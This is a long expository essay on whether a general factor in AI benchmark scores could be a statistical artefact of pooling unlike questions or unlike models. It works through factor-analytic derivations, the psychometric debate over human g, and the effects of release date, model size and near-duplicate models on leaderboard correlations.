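# Can a general factor in AI benchmark scores be an artefact of mixed populations?

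## Score tables, correlations and what a general factor claims

A general factor is a single unobserved variable that accounts for most of the correlation among a set of tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that one underlying variable, g, causes this pattern. His proposal led to factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that researchers now also use to study AI. Language models show a strong general factor across benchmarks, which researchers often interpret as general capability. But a factor is a property of a table of scores, so it depends on which questions the table includes and which test takers answered them. A table that combines unlike questions, or unlike test takers, may show a general factor that its parts would not show alone.

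### The score table

Each row of a score table belongs to one test taker, which may be a person or an AI model. Each column holds the scores on one item (a single question or prompt with a scored answer) or one benchmark (a collection of items). Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed a table with 591 language models as rows and 12 tests as columns. The tests included HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

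The correlation between two columns measures how closely they rise and fall together from row to row. To compute it, one converts each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its column's average, multiplies the two converted scores in each row, and averages the products. The result lies between −1 and +1. It does not depend on the columns' averages, so two columns can correlate almost perfectly even if every test taker scores far lower on one of them.

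Psychologists call it a positive manifold when all the tests in a battery correlate positively with one another. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, defines it for AI benchmarks as a correlation above zero between every pair of benchmarks, computed on at least five models that have both scores. Positive manifolds are very common in human test data. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* found positive correlations between all 55 pairs of 11 tests taken by 217 Ecuadorian adults. The pattern is less consistent for single test items than for whole tests. *g versus c* (2021), a pair of meta-analyses, notes that tables of item correlations often contain low, zero and even negative values.

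### The one-factor model

Spearman's model accounts for a positive manifold with very little machinery. Each standardised score is a sum of two parts:

score = λ × factor + remainder

Each test taker has one factor value, which is the same for every column. Across test takers, these values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each column has a fixed loading, λ, equal to the correlation between that column's scores and the factor. The remainder includes everything else that affects the score, such as luck and any skill that only that test needs. The model assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other.

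The correlation between two columns then follows. Since both columns are in standard units, it is the average over test takers of

(λ₁ × factor + remainder₁) × (λ₂ × factor + remainder₂).

Multiplying out gives four terms. Three contain a remainder times something uncorrelated with it, so they average to zero. The fourth is λ₁λ₂ × factor², and the average of factor² is 1, so the correlation between the two columns is λ₁λ₂.

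Suppose tests A, B and C have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The model implies correlations of 0.56 between A and B, 0.48 between A and C, and 0.42 between B and C. An analyst who sees only the correlations can recover the square of A's loading as 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. Three tests are not enough to check the model, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. Adding a fourth test, D, with a loading of 0.5 makes a check possible. D correlates at 0.40 with A and 0.35 with B, and the model requires r(AC) × r(BD) to equal r(AD) × r(BC), because each side is the product of all four loadings. Here both sides equal 0.168. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a commentary on the early disputes, explains that Spearman used the differences between such products, called tetrads, to look for a general factor in his data.

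The same loadings give the "percentage of variance explained". Each standardised score has a variance of 1, of which λ² comes from the factor and 1 − λ² from the remainder. Averaging λ² over the columns gives the factor's share of the variance in the whole table.

| Test | Loading on the factor | Variance from the factor | Loading on the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
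| B | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Share of all variance | | 50% | 66% |

The last column of the table gives the loadings on the first principal component, which many studies use as a stand-in for the general factor. This component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance. Computing it involves no hypothesis about where the scores came from, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2016) describes the procedure as purely algebraic in the textbook chapter *Factor Models*. Because the component is a sum of scores, it includes part of each test's remainder along with what the tests share. Its loadings are therefore too high to reproduce the correlations. The product of the loadings for A and B is 0.85 × 0.82, or about 0.70, while the two tests correlate at only 0.56.

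The first principal component explains more of the variance than a general factor does, and the gap is largest in tables with few columns. If all p columns correlate with each other at the same value r, the factor explains a share r of the variance and the component explains r + (1 − r)/p. With three uncorrelated columns, the component explains 33% of the variance and the factor explains none. With twelve columns correlating at 0.5, the component explains 54% and the factor 50%.

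### The human yardstick

In people, according to the literature that Ilić and Gignac review, the average correlation across a wide range of cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. These ranges are consistent, because when all the correlations are equal, the factor's share of the variance equals the correlation. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% for the first principal component, while Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, an essay against the usual reading of g, puts the typical share at around a third.

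Some of that spread comes from the method and some from the choice of people. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, applied several analyses to the same four tests in a large British health study, with participants aged 44 to 81. The first principal component accounted for 55% of the variance, and a general factor accounted for 40%. After they corrected the scores for age and sex, the factor's share fell to 32%, so about a fifth of it had depended on differences in age and sex among the participants. The one-factor model met the standard of fit they had set in advance only after they allowed two reasoning tests to correlate beyond what the factor explained. Such percentages are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same kind of calculation and a similar range of test takers.

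### Three claims under one name

People who report a general factor may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The most modest claim is that **one number can summarise the scores**. This claim is descriptive, so the percentage of variance is the right evidence for it. It is also the easiest to satisfy. Shalizi points out that when all the correlations in a table are positive, a theorem about matrices guarantees a leading component on which every column has a positive weight, but not how large that component is. Even a fairly large factor can leave out much of the variance, as in the three-test example, where half lies outside the factor.

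A stronger claim is that **one cause produces the correlations**. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", a statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single capacity that would explain it. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) makes the same distinction by asking whether g causes test performance or results from it. Whether the correlations in people have a single cause is unsettled. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) treats g as a universal statistical finding but calls the cause of the covariation a mystery.

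The remaining claim is that **the same structure holds inside every group of test takers**. A factor in the full table does not establish this, so the groups have to be examined separately. Cox and colleagues split their sample at about age 63 and estimated the loadings in each half. The loadings were similar, for instance 0.54 and 0.49 on a symbol-matching test and 0.61 and 0.57 on verbal and numerical reasoning, although one formal test detected a small difference. They found no significant difference in structure between men and women. Finding one factor in each of many groups is weaker evidence than finding similar loadings, because it need not be the same factor each time. A British Psychological Society digest makes this point about work by Warne and Burningham, who analysed test data from many non-Western samples, though it adds that a shared factor is the obvious explanation.

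### Thomson's dice and the argument over human g

The argument against inferring a single cause from a general factor is over a century old. If three independent abilities, x, y and z, vary equally across people, and test A draws equally on x and y, test B on y and z, and test C on x and z, then every pair of tests shares one ability and correlates at 0.5. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, even though no ability enters all three tests. Each loading is about 0.71 and the factor explains half the variance, which makes it as strong as the factors human test batteries usually give.

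*A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) describes tests built from dice that correlated without a general factor. Each test score was the sum of a set of dice, and two tests correlated because some dice counted towards both. The correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each test, so tests of 20 and 21 dice with five in common correlate at 0.244. Thomson's ten tests used 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards between two and five. He compared the resulting correlations with those from a design in which 19 dice counted towards all ten tests. The average difference was 0.016, and Thomson estimated that an investigator would need more than a thousand subjects even to begin telling the two designs apart. His students then threw the dice for an imaginary class of 36 boys, and the scores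 met Spearman's criterion for a general factor.

Spearman had argued that without a general factor, tests would fall into separate clusters, with high correlations within each cluster and low correlations between them. Thomson replied that this holds only if the smaller factors do not overlap. He had deliberately arranged the dice in his demonstration, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because the mathematics did not settle the question.

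In later versions Thomson dropped the special arrangement and assumed that each test samples at random from one large pool of small abilities, which he called bonds. If test 1 uses a fraction p₁ of the pool and test 2 a fraction p₂, the expected overlap is a fraction p₁p₂ of the pool, and the same formula gives an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂). This is λ₁λ₂ again, with each loading equal to √p. Tredoux argues from this equivalence that Thomson's model restates Spearman's rather than competing with it, because the pool is already general ability divided into pieces. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, agree that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but hold that they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

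Shalizi revived Thomson's argument with a computer simulation. He gave 1,000 simulated people 2,766 independent abilities. Each of 11 tests added up several hundred of these abilities, and only three abilities entered every test. One factor nevertheless described 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard statistical test for having a single factor. He notes that this run was on the high side, and the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%.

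Another of Shalizi's exercises is perhaps more useful for reading AI results. He filled correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random positive numbers and kept the tables that were mathematically possible. Across a thousand such tables, the best single factor described 47% of the variance on average, even though the tables need not obey the one-factor model. In his first table, the loadings of two tests implied a correlation of about 0.52, but the actual figure was 0.24. A single factor can therefore describe a large percentage of the variance and still fail to reproduce the correlations, so the product rule is needed to test the model.

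*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (2013), a reply by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, disputes Shalizi's suggestion that intelligence tests correlate because their makers design them to. Dalliard lists batteries whose designers rejected or ignored g but still got a positive manifold. The 1989 revision of the Woodcock-Johnson test was built on the view that g is a statistical artefact, yet its 29 subtests all correlate positively, at between 0.05 and 0.73. When one group of people took three separately developed batteries, 42 tests in all, all 861 correlations were positive, and the general factors from the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable. Dalliard also says Shalizi ignored evidence from outside the correlation table, such as the power of g to predict school and job performance.

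Dalliard's reply is persuasive that positive correlations among human tests need explaining and that test design does not explain them away. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they have a single cause. Dalliard objects to Thomson's sampling model because brain damage can destroy one ability and spare another that normally correlates with it, which is hard to explain if the two share many elements. But Dalliard grants that the sampling and single-cause models account equally well for the observed correlations, and concludes that sampling offers an alternative account of g but does not refute it, much as height is a real dimension of difference between people even though it is the sum of many bones. Shalizi allows that a single underlying variable may exist, but argues that factor analysis gives no evidence for it. He also concedes that Thomson's model produces too clean a factor,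 since his simulated scores passed a test for a single factor that real intelligence tests fail. The two disagree largely about whether a good summary deserves to be called a real thing, which a correlation table cannot settle.

In both Thomson's dice and Shalizi's simulated abilities, every test taker comes from one population and faces the same tests. Actual score tables may not meet these conditions, and correlations are sensitive to them. In Shalizi's random data, where scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, keeping only the people who score above 120 on the first test cuts its correlation with the fifth from 0.24 to 0.02. Selection of this kind narrows what a table covers, while mixing widens it. The questions can be mixed, when different test takers answer unrelated sets and the results go into the same columns. The test takers can also be mixed, when models of very different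 strength become rows of a single table and the analysis treats them as one group.

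## When test takers answer questions from different sets

In most tests, everyone answers the same questions, so each column of the score table belongs to one question. Some testing programmes instead draw each test taker's questions from a large pool, so the column headed "item 1" holds each person's answer to whichever question they got first. If the pool contains questions that measure unrelated things, a single column mixes them. *Heterogeneous item populations across individuals* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2021) derives how this mixing affects correlations and loadings. *On the effect of items measuring different factors across individuals* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2024) is the peer-reviewed version, published in *Communications in Statistics*.

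They found that such a table can show a clear general factor even when the questions measure unrelated abilities. The factor's strength depends on whether each test taker's questions all come from the same set.

### The model

Suppose the pool contains q prompt sets, and the questions in set k all measure one ability, f_k. Every test taker has some level of every ability, including those that their own questions never touch. A test taker's score on a question from set k is

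score = λ × f_k + remainder

This is Spearman's one-factor model, applied to each set separately, with the usual assumptions about the factor and the remainders.

The simplest form of the model makes three further assumptions. All questions have the same loading λ, whichever set they come from. All questions have the same average score, so none is harder than another. The abilities behind different sets are uncorrelated, so someone's performance on one set doesn't help predict their performance on another.

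### One set per test taker

Suppose that a pool of questions has two sets, one testing spelling and the other memory for faces, and that these abilities are unrelated. Half the test takers answer only the spelling questions and the other half only the face questions. Someone then merges the results into one table without recording who answered which questions.

In the spelling half, every score depends on the same ability, so the product of the first two scores averages λ², as in any one-factor model with equal loadings. In the other half, every score depends on memory for faces instead, and the product again averages λ². The average over the whole table is therefore ½λ² + ½λ² = λ². Both columns have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so λ² is also their correlation.

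Adding more sets does not change the pooled correlation, because it is an average of terms that all equal λ². With λ = 0.9, the pooled correlation is 0.81 and the pooled loading is 0.9 for one, two or three sets. Beauducel and Hilger show that the result holds even if each test taker has a set of their own, unrelated to everyone else's.

This happens because a correlation multiplies only scores in the same row. No row contains both a spelling score and a face score, so the relation between the two abilities doesn't affect the calculation. The pooled correlation would be λ² even if spelling and memory for faces were strongly related.

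Beauducel and Hilger consider it unlikely that each test taker would get questions from only one set if the questions were drawn at random. With two equally likely sets and ten questions, the chance that all ten come from the same set is 1 in 512. But this can easily happen by design, for example when two schools use different tests and a researcher combines the results in one table. Beauducel and Hilger point out that it can also happen when everyone answers the same questions but people interpret them differently. If some people read every question about "stress" as being about workload, and others read every one as being about worry, the table may still show a single factor.

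### Why the scores alone cannot reveal it

Beauducel and Hilger's theorem for this arrangement concerns only covariances, so it doesn't rule out that some other statistic could reveal the two sets. If the abilities and remainders are normally distributed, no statistic can reveal them. This follows from their model but goes beyond the theorem in their 2021 paper.

In both the spelling half and the face half, each score is a sum of normal variables, and a test taker's full row of scores follows a joint normal distribution. Averages, variances and correlations fully determine such a distribution. In both halves every average is 0, every variance is 1 and every correlation is λ², so the two distributions are identical. Merging the halves therefore gives the same distribution again, which is also the one that a single set with a single factor would produce.

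Because the scores have exactly the same distribution in both cases, no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two, whether it uses scatterplots, clustering methods or tests of model fit, and however large the sample.

The argument holds only if the sets match each other. Suppose the spelling questions have a loading of 0.9 and the face questions have a loading of 0.5. The pooled correlation is then (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.53. The one-factor model still fits the correlations, but the rows come from two different normal distributions, and a large enough sample could show that the mixture is not normal.

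If the pattern of loadings differs as well, even the correlations can reveal the mixing. Suppose that in the spelling set columns 1 and 2 have loadings of 0.9 and columns 3 and 4 have loadings of 0.3, and that in the face set these loadings are swapped. Columns 1 and 2 then correlate at (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45, and so do columns 3 and 4. Every other pair correlates at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A single factor requires r(12) × r(34) to equal r(13) × r(24), but the first product is 0.20 and the second is 0.07. Unequal average scores also affect the correlations, because they add between-group covariance.

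Information from outside the score table can also show whether test takers answered questions from different sets. Suppose everyone in the example takes a second test, drawn from the set they did not answer before. Their new scores would be uncorrelated with their old ones. If there were only one set, scores on a second test from it would correlate with the first scores as strongly as the questions allow. The same score table is compatible with both results, so a factor estimated from it may give no information about how a test taker would do on another test taker's questions.

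### Sets mixed within test takers

Now suppose that the computer chooses a set at random for every slot, separately for each test taker. With two equally likely sets, the first two slots can be filled in four ways, each of which applies to a quarter of the test takers:

| First slot | Second slot | Average product of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Spelling | λ² |
| Spelling | Faces | 0 |
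| Faces | Spelling | 0 |
| Faces | Faces | λ² |

The average over the four combinations is λ²/2. With three sets, three of the nine combinations match, so the correlation is λ²/3. With q sets, two slots match with probability 1/q, so the correlation is λ²/q.

Since this holds for every pair of columns, a one-factor model fits the correlations exactly. Each column has a loading of λ/√q, and its remainder has a variance of 1 − λ²/q. (The 2021 paper prints a smaller remainder, which would leave the total variance below 1, but this does not affect its correlations or loadings.)

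The two arrangements give the following results for λ = 0.9:

| Number of unrelated sets | One set per test taker: correlation | One set per test taker: loading | Sets mixed within test takers: correlation | Sets mixed within test takers: loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

A loading cannot exceed 1, so two unrelated sets cannot give a pooled loading above 1/√2, or about 0.71. The limit is 0.58 for three sets and 0.50 for four. Beauducel and Hilger conclude that a pooled loading above 0.71 rules out a mixture of unrelated sets. The limits apply to population loadings, and an estimate from a small sample could exceed them by chance.

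A loading below the limit is weak evidence of the number of sets. A pooled loading of 0.50 could come from one set with loadings of 0.50, two with loadings of 0.71, or three with loadings of 0.87. Four sets could produce it only if every question measured its ability perfectly, which Beauducel and Hilger regard as extremely unlikely.

With two sets and a loading of λ = 0.9, the pooled factor accounts for about 41% of the variance, which is within the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac report for human test batteries. But 0.9 is a very high loading for a single question. With a loading of 0.6, the pooled correlation is only 0.18, and the factor accounts for 18% of the variance. Mixing unrelated questions slot by slot weakens a factor considerably, and the factor stays strong only if the questions have very high loadings.

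The pooled factor also has a different meaning in the two arrangements. When sets are mixed within test takers, the factor behaves exactly like the sum of the q abilities, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Each column has a correlation of λ/√q with this sum, and what is left over is uncorrelated between columns. The factor is a real property of each test taker and predicts how they will do on further questions drawn in the same way, but it isn't a single ability. With one set per test taker, the factor is spelling for some people and memory for faces for others, so ranking them all on it compares different abilities.

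Mixing within test takers also changes the shape of the data. In the two-set example, scores on any two columns correlate at λ² for half the test takers and not at all for the other half. The scatterplot therefore differs from that of a normal distribution with the same overall correlation, and Beauducel and Hilger use this difference to build an index for detecting mixed sets.

### Related sets and questions of unequal difficulty

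Questions in one pool usually have something in common, so completely unrelated sets are an extreme case. If the abilities behind any two sets correlate at φ, a pair of slots from different sets contributes λ²φ where it previously contributed 0. The pooled correlation becomes

λ² × [1/q + φ(1 − 1/q)]

and the loading is its square root. With λ = 0.9 and φ = 0.4, two sets give a correlation of 0.57 and a loading of 0.75, and three sets give 0.49 and 0.70. As the number of sets grows, the correlation falls towards λ²φ, which is 0.32 in this example. This is the part that comes from what all the sets share, and no amount of mixing removes it.

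Variation in difficulty works in the other direction. Suppose the questions within each set differ in their average scores, and let ω be the variance of these averages, measured against a variance of 1 for the scores on any one question. Test takers who get an easy question in a slot score higher there than those who get a hard one. This adds ω to the variance of the column. It adds nothing to the covariance between columns, because being given an easy question in one slot does not make an easy question more likely in the next. For unrelated sets, the correlation is therefore

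λ² / [q(1 + ω)].

When ω = 1, two unrelated sets cannot give a loading above 0.50. With λ = 0.9, they give a correlation of 0.20 and a loading of 0.45.

An analyst who sees only the correlations cannot separate these influences. A correlation of 0.405 could come from two unrelated sets of equally difficult questions with λ = 0.9, or from a single set with the same loading and ω = 1, because both cases halve λ² = 0.81. Beauducel and Hilger note more generally that the number of sets, the relation between them and the spread of difficulty all affect the same loading.

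### How far the 0.71 limit reaches

The limit of 0.71 on the pooled loading depends on how the slots are filled. In the model with equal averages and unrelated abilities, the pooled correlation is λ² multiplied by the probability that two of a test taker's slots come from the same set. When that probability is 1/2, the highest possible loading is 0.71. When each test taker answers questions from only one set, the probability is 1, so the loading can be as high as 1, and a pooled loading of 0.95 is not evidence against that arrangement.

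Many real tables may lie between the two. If 40% of test takers get all their questions from one set, and the rest get a random mix of two, the probability of a match is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The highest possible loading is then 0.84.

The limit also assumes that the sets are equally common. The 2021 paper derives it for equal shares, but the same model gives the result for unequal ones. If a slot comes from set k with probability p_k, two slots both come from that set with probability p_k². Adding these up, the factor 1/q becomes the sum of the squared shares:

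correlation = λ² × (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_q²)

| Shares of two unrelated sets | Sum of squared shares | Highest possible loading | Loading when λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

An even split between two sets gives the lowest ceiling, so any uneven split can exceed 0.71. Because λ cannot exceed 1, the squared pooled loading cannot exceed the sum of the squared shares, which cannot exceed the largest share. If the slots are filled independently and the sets are unrelated, a pooled loading of 0.91 therefore means that one set supplies at least 82% of the questions, though the table may still be mixed.

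The maximum loading is also higher when the abilities behind the two sets are correlated. If the sets are equally common, a correlation of 0.4 allows a loading of up to 0.84, and a correlation of 0.28 is enough for 0.80. A loading above 0.71 is therefore evidence against two unrelated sets, but it doesn't establish that all the questions measure the same thing.

The limit of 0.71 applies to loadings on the factor. Loadings on the first principal component are higher, especially when there are few columns. With two equally common sets, λ = 0.9 and five columns, the factor's loadings are 0.64, but the component explains 0.405 + 0.595/5 = 52% of the variance and has loadings of 0.72. A study can therefore report component loadings above 0.71 even when the conditions for the limit hold.

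The other restriction is more serious, because it affects any table whose columns are totals over many questions. Suppose that each column is the total of 20 slots, filled at random from two unrelated sets with λ = 0.5. Single slots correlate at only 0.125, with loadings of 0.35. For totals of m slots that all correlate at r, the correlation between two totals is

m × r / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

which is 0.74 for these totals, and gives a loading of 0.86. Adding up many questions averages out the remainders, while each total still contains roughly ten questions from each set. Both totals then measure the same sum of two abilities. Much as in Thomson's sampling model, the columns correlate because they draw on the same mixture, and with long enough totals the correlation approaches 1. The 0.71 limit applies to totals only if all the questions behind a test taker's score in a column come from one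 set, and the set is chosen afresh for each column.

### Equal loadings do not make factors the same

To check whether a test measures the same thing in two groups, researchers usually compare the loadings. If the loadings match, they call this factorial invariance. Stricter versions also require matching averages and remainders. Maraun and Heene (2016), in *A note on the implications of factorial invariance*, found no basis for the widespread belief that the degree of invariance is central to deciding whether the factors in different populations are equivalent, at least in the technical, statistical senses of equivalence. Beauducel and Hilger started from this paper, which they knew from its online publication in 2015.

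When each test taker answers only one set, the spelling group and the face group have the same loadings, averages and remainder variances, so they pass every test of invariance. But the factor is spelling in one group and memory for faces in the other, and the two are uncorrelated. Equal loadings show that the groups' structures have the same form, but showing that they concern the same ability requires other evidence.

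That further evidence often comes from the questions themselves. Cox and colleagues found similar loadings in younger and older adults, and because both groups had taken the same four tests, there is good reason to think that the factor was the same. This evidence is not conclusive, since people may approach the same test in different ways, but the analyst lacks it when the groups answer different questions and only the score table is available.

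Unequal loadings are not conclusive either. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives the example of radar stations tracking several aeroplanes. In the factor model, each aeroplane is a factor, and its reflected signal at each station supplies the loadings. The loadings change continuously as the aeroplanes move, even though the aeroplanes themselves stay the same.

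### Pooled factors and individual people

The psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues have studied a related kind of mixing, in which everyone answers the same questions but the loadings differ from person to person. In *How to improve the regression factor score predictor*, Beauducel, Hilger and Weide (2025) explain this using intelligence tests. A person's factor value is their intellectual capacity, and their loading on a task describes how much they use that capacity to solve it. Someone with a low loading may rely on other traits instead.

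Kelderman and Molenaar proved in *The effect of individual differences in factor loadings* (2007) that if each person's loadings vary independently of one another and follow normal distributions, the pooled covariances are the same as in a model where everyone has the same loadings. This is because the average product of two independent quantities is the product of their averages. The covariance between two tests therefore depends only on the average loadings, and the variation around those averages becomes part of the remainders.

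This can hide large differences between people. Suppose the loadings on every test average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the scores have a variance of 1. The pooled correlations are all 0.25, as in an ordinary one-factor model with loadings of 0.5. But on any given test, about 16% of people have a negative loading, so a higher factor value lowers their expected score. Molenaar (2003) warns of this in *State Space Techniques in Structural Equation Modeling*: all the pooled loadings can be positive although many individuals have loadings near or below zero.

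If a person's loadings tend to be high or low together, the exact equivalence no longer holds. Molenaar notes that a one-factor model may still fit acceptably, but its loadings don't estimate the average of the individual loadings. In simulations he reports, a standard model with few factors could fit pooled data well even when people had different *numbers* of factors. *The relationship between the structure of interindividual and intraindividual variability* (2003) reports another simulation, in which the pooled factor solution was entirely unrelated to the structure of any of the simulated people. These simulations show that such results are possible, but not how common they are in real data.

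Varying loadings, unlike one set per test taker, make the scores non-normal, because multiplying a normally distributed loading by a normally distributed factor value gives a score that is not normal. The shape of the distribution therefore provides evidence that the covariances don't, and Kelderman and Molenaar recommended testing the scores for normality. This evidence is weak because many other things make scores non-normal, as Beauducel and colleagues point out. Beauducel and colleagues also report Kelderman and Molenaar's finding that the standard test of model fit has little power to detect varying loadings.

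Molenaar's preferred remedy is to measure each person many times and analyse the variation within that person. This is also the only way to estimate correlations for individuals when each has their own structure, because a correlation can't be computed from a single row of scores. According to Molenaar, results from a pooled analysis apply to individuals only if everyone has the same number of factors, loadings, error variances and correlations between factors, and the process is stable over time.

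*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) tested how far real people depart from these conditions. Over about six months, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 each completed nine tasks on roughly 100 days. The tasks measured perceptual speed, working memory and episodic memory (memory for things recently seen or learned). For each person, the researchers computed how scores on the nine tasks rose and fell together from day to day, and compared this with the usual correlations between people.

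The two kinds of structure differed substantially. Schmiedek and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical correlation tables and grows as the tables become less alike. The average divergence between a person's own table and the matching table of differences between people was 5.90, while sampling error alone would have produced about 0.85. When they replaced the between-person table with one for three unrelated abilities, the divergence was 0.80, and with one for a single general ability it was 11.36. People's own tables also differed from one another more than chance would explain.

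The general factor was much weaker within people than between them. The researchers measured its strength with an index that reaches 3 when all nine tasks contribute equally to the leading component. The index averaged 2.93 for differences between people and 2.08 for changes within a person. The within-person figure fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed gradual trends, such as improvement with practice. Much of the apparent general factor within people therefore arose because their performance on many tasks changed together over the months.

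These results support Molenaar's warning about applying a pooled factor to individuals, but they do not show that mixing created the factor. All 101 people took the same nine tasks, and lasting differences between them can produce a real general factor that has no counterpart in daily fluctuations. Schmiedek and colleagues give genetic differences as an example, since these exist between people but do not change from day to day. The pooled correlations failed to predict an individual's good and bad days. Once the trends were removed, using the pooled correlations to predict a person's score on one task from that day's other eight scores worked no better, for almost all tasks, than guessing the person's own average.

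## When models of very different strength are pooled

A table can mix populations even when every test taker answers the same questions. A leaderboard may list a small model from 2022 beside a much stronger one from 2026, as if both came from a single population. Pooling test takers with different average scores can create a strong general factor even when the tests are uncorrelated inside every group, whereas mixing unrelated prompt sets with equal average scores can only preserve or weaken the correlations inside each set.

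### Within-group and between-group covariance

The covariance of two columns is the average product of their deviations from the column averages. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. When the rows fall into groups, each deviation has two parts: the distance from the score to its group's average, and the distance from the group's average to the overall average. Multiplying the deviations for two columns gives four terms. Two of them multiply a distance that is the same for the whole group by individual distances that average to zero, so they drop out. The remaining two make up the law of total covariance:

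pooled covariance = average within-group covariance + covariance of the group averages

Suppose half the models in a table are weak and half are strong. Within each group, every test has a standard deviation of 1 and no two tests correlate. The strong models score 4 points higher on average on every test, so the group averages lie 2 below and 2 above the overall average. For any two tests, the within-group covariance is 0 and the between-group covariance is 2 × 2 = 4. Each test has a pooled variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so every pair of tests correlates at 4/5 = 0.8.

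With five such tests, the first principal component explains 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 84% of the variance. The general factor accounts for 80%, about twice its share in human test batteries. Yet among the strong models, the score on one test does not predict the score on another. The loadings are 0.89, well above the limit of 0.71 for two unrelated prompt sets, because that limit applies to mixing questions rather than test takers.

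More generally, if one group makes up a share p of the rows and leads by d within-group standard deviations on every test, the group averages have a variance of p(1 − p)d². The pooled correlation is

r = p(1 − p)d² / [1 + p(1 − p)d²]

| Gap between the groups (d) | Correlation with equal groups | Correlation when one group has 10% of the rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
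| 3 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

A gap of two standard deviations between the group means is enough to match the average correlation between human cognitive tests, even if the benchmark scores are uncorrelated within each group. If the scores are already positively correlated within the groups, pooling raises the correlation further. For two groups of equal size with a within-group correlation of 0.5 and the same gap, the pooled correlation is (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75.

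The strong group's lead can differ from test to test. If it leads by d₁ on one test and d₂ on another, the between-group covariance is p(1 − p)d₁d₂. This has the same product form as Spearman's λ₁λ₂, so two groups with no internal correlation fit the one-factor model exactly, and the tetrad check cannot detect the mixture. If a group leads on one test and trails on the other, the between-group covariance is negative, so pooling two groups with no internal correlation creates a positive manifold only if one group leads on every test. With three or more groups, one factor is enough only if the gaps between groups keep the same proportions from test to test.

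### Release date, size and developer

The same law applies to AI models, which differ gradually rather than falling into two groups. Suppose that scores on different tests are uncorrelated among models released at the same time, and that the average score on every test rises each year by one standard deviation, measured among such models. If releases are spread evenly over T years, the variance of the averages is T²/12. The pooled correlation is then 0.08 for a table covering one year, 0.25 for two years, 0.57 for four and 0.75 for six. The general factor becomes stronger only because the table covers a longer period.

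Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks, using only pairs with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with sparse data over a long period will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. It thinks this partly explains the high correlations for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although current models do differ on both.

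Size, usually measured by the number of parameters, works in much the same way. Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so some of the covariance in a table that runs from very small to very large models comes from differences in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the average correlation among 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicts. Size and date also overlap, since developers have built larger models over time, so adding up the covariance that each explains would count some of it twice.

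Pooling models from different developers has a less predictable effect, and can strengthen or weaken a general factor. If the best-funded developers lead on every benchmark, pooling raises all the correlations. But developers also specialise. A company that concentrates on mathematics and neglects instruction following will have a high average score on the first and a low one on the second, which lowers the correlation between the two.

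### Near-duplicate models

Many rows in public leaderboards are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of the same few base models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn that these near-duplicates make results look more precise than they are and bias the estimated structure towards the dominant families. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analysed more than 8,400 model evaluations but counted only about 700 distinct model families.

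Copying does not create correlation by itself. If every model in a table appears ten times, the averages, variances and correlations stay the same, but the apparent sample size is ten times larger. When two tests are unrelated, the standard error of their correlation is roughly 1/√n. For 4,000 independent models it is 0.016. If the 4,000 rows are 100 models that each appear 40 times, it is 0.10, so an analyst who ignores the copying will report confidence intervals about six times too narrow.

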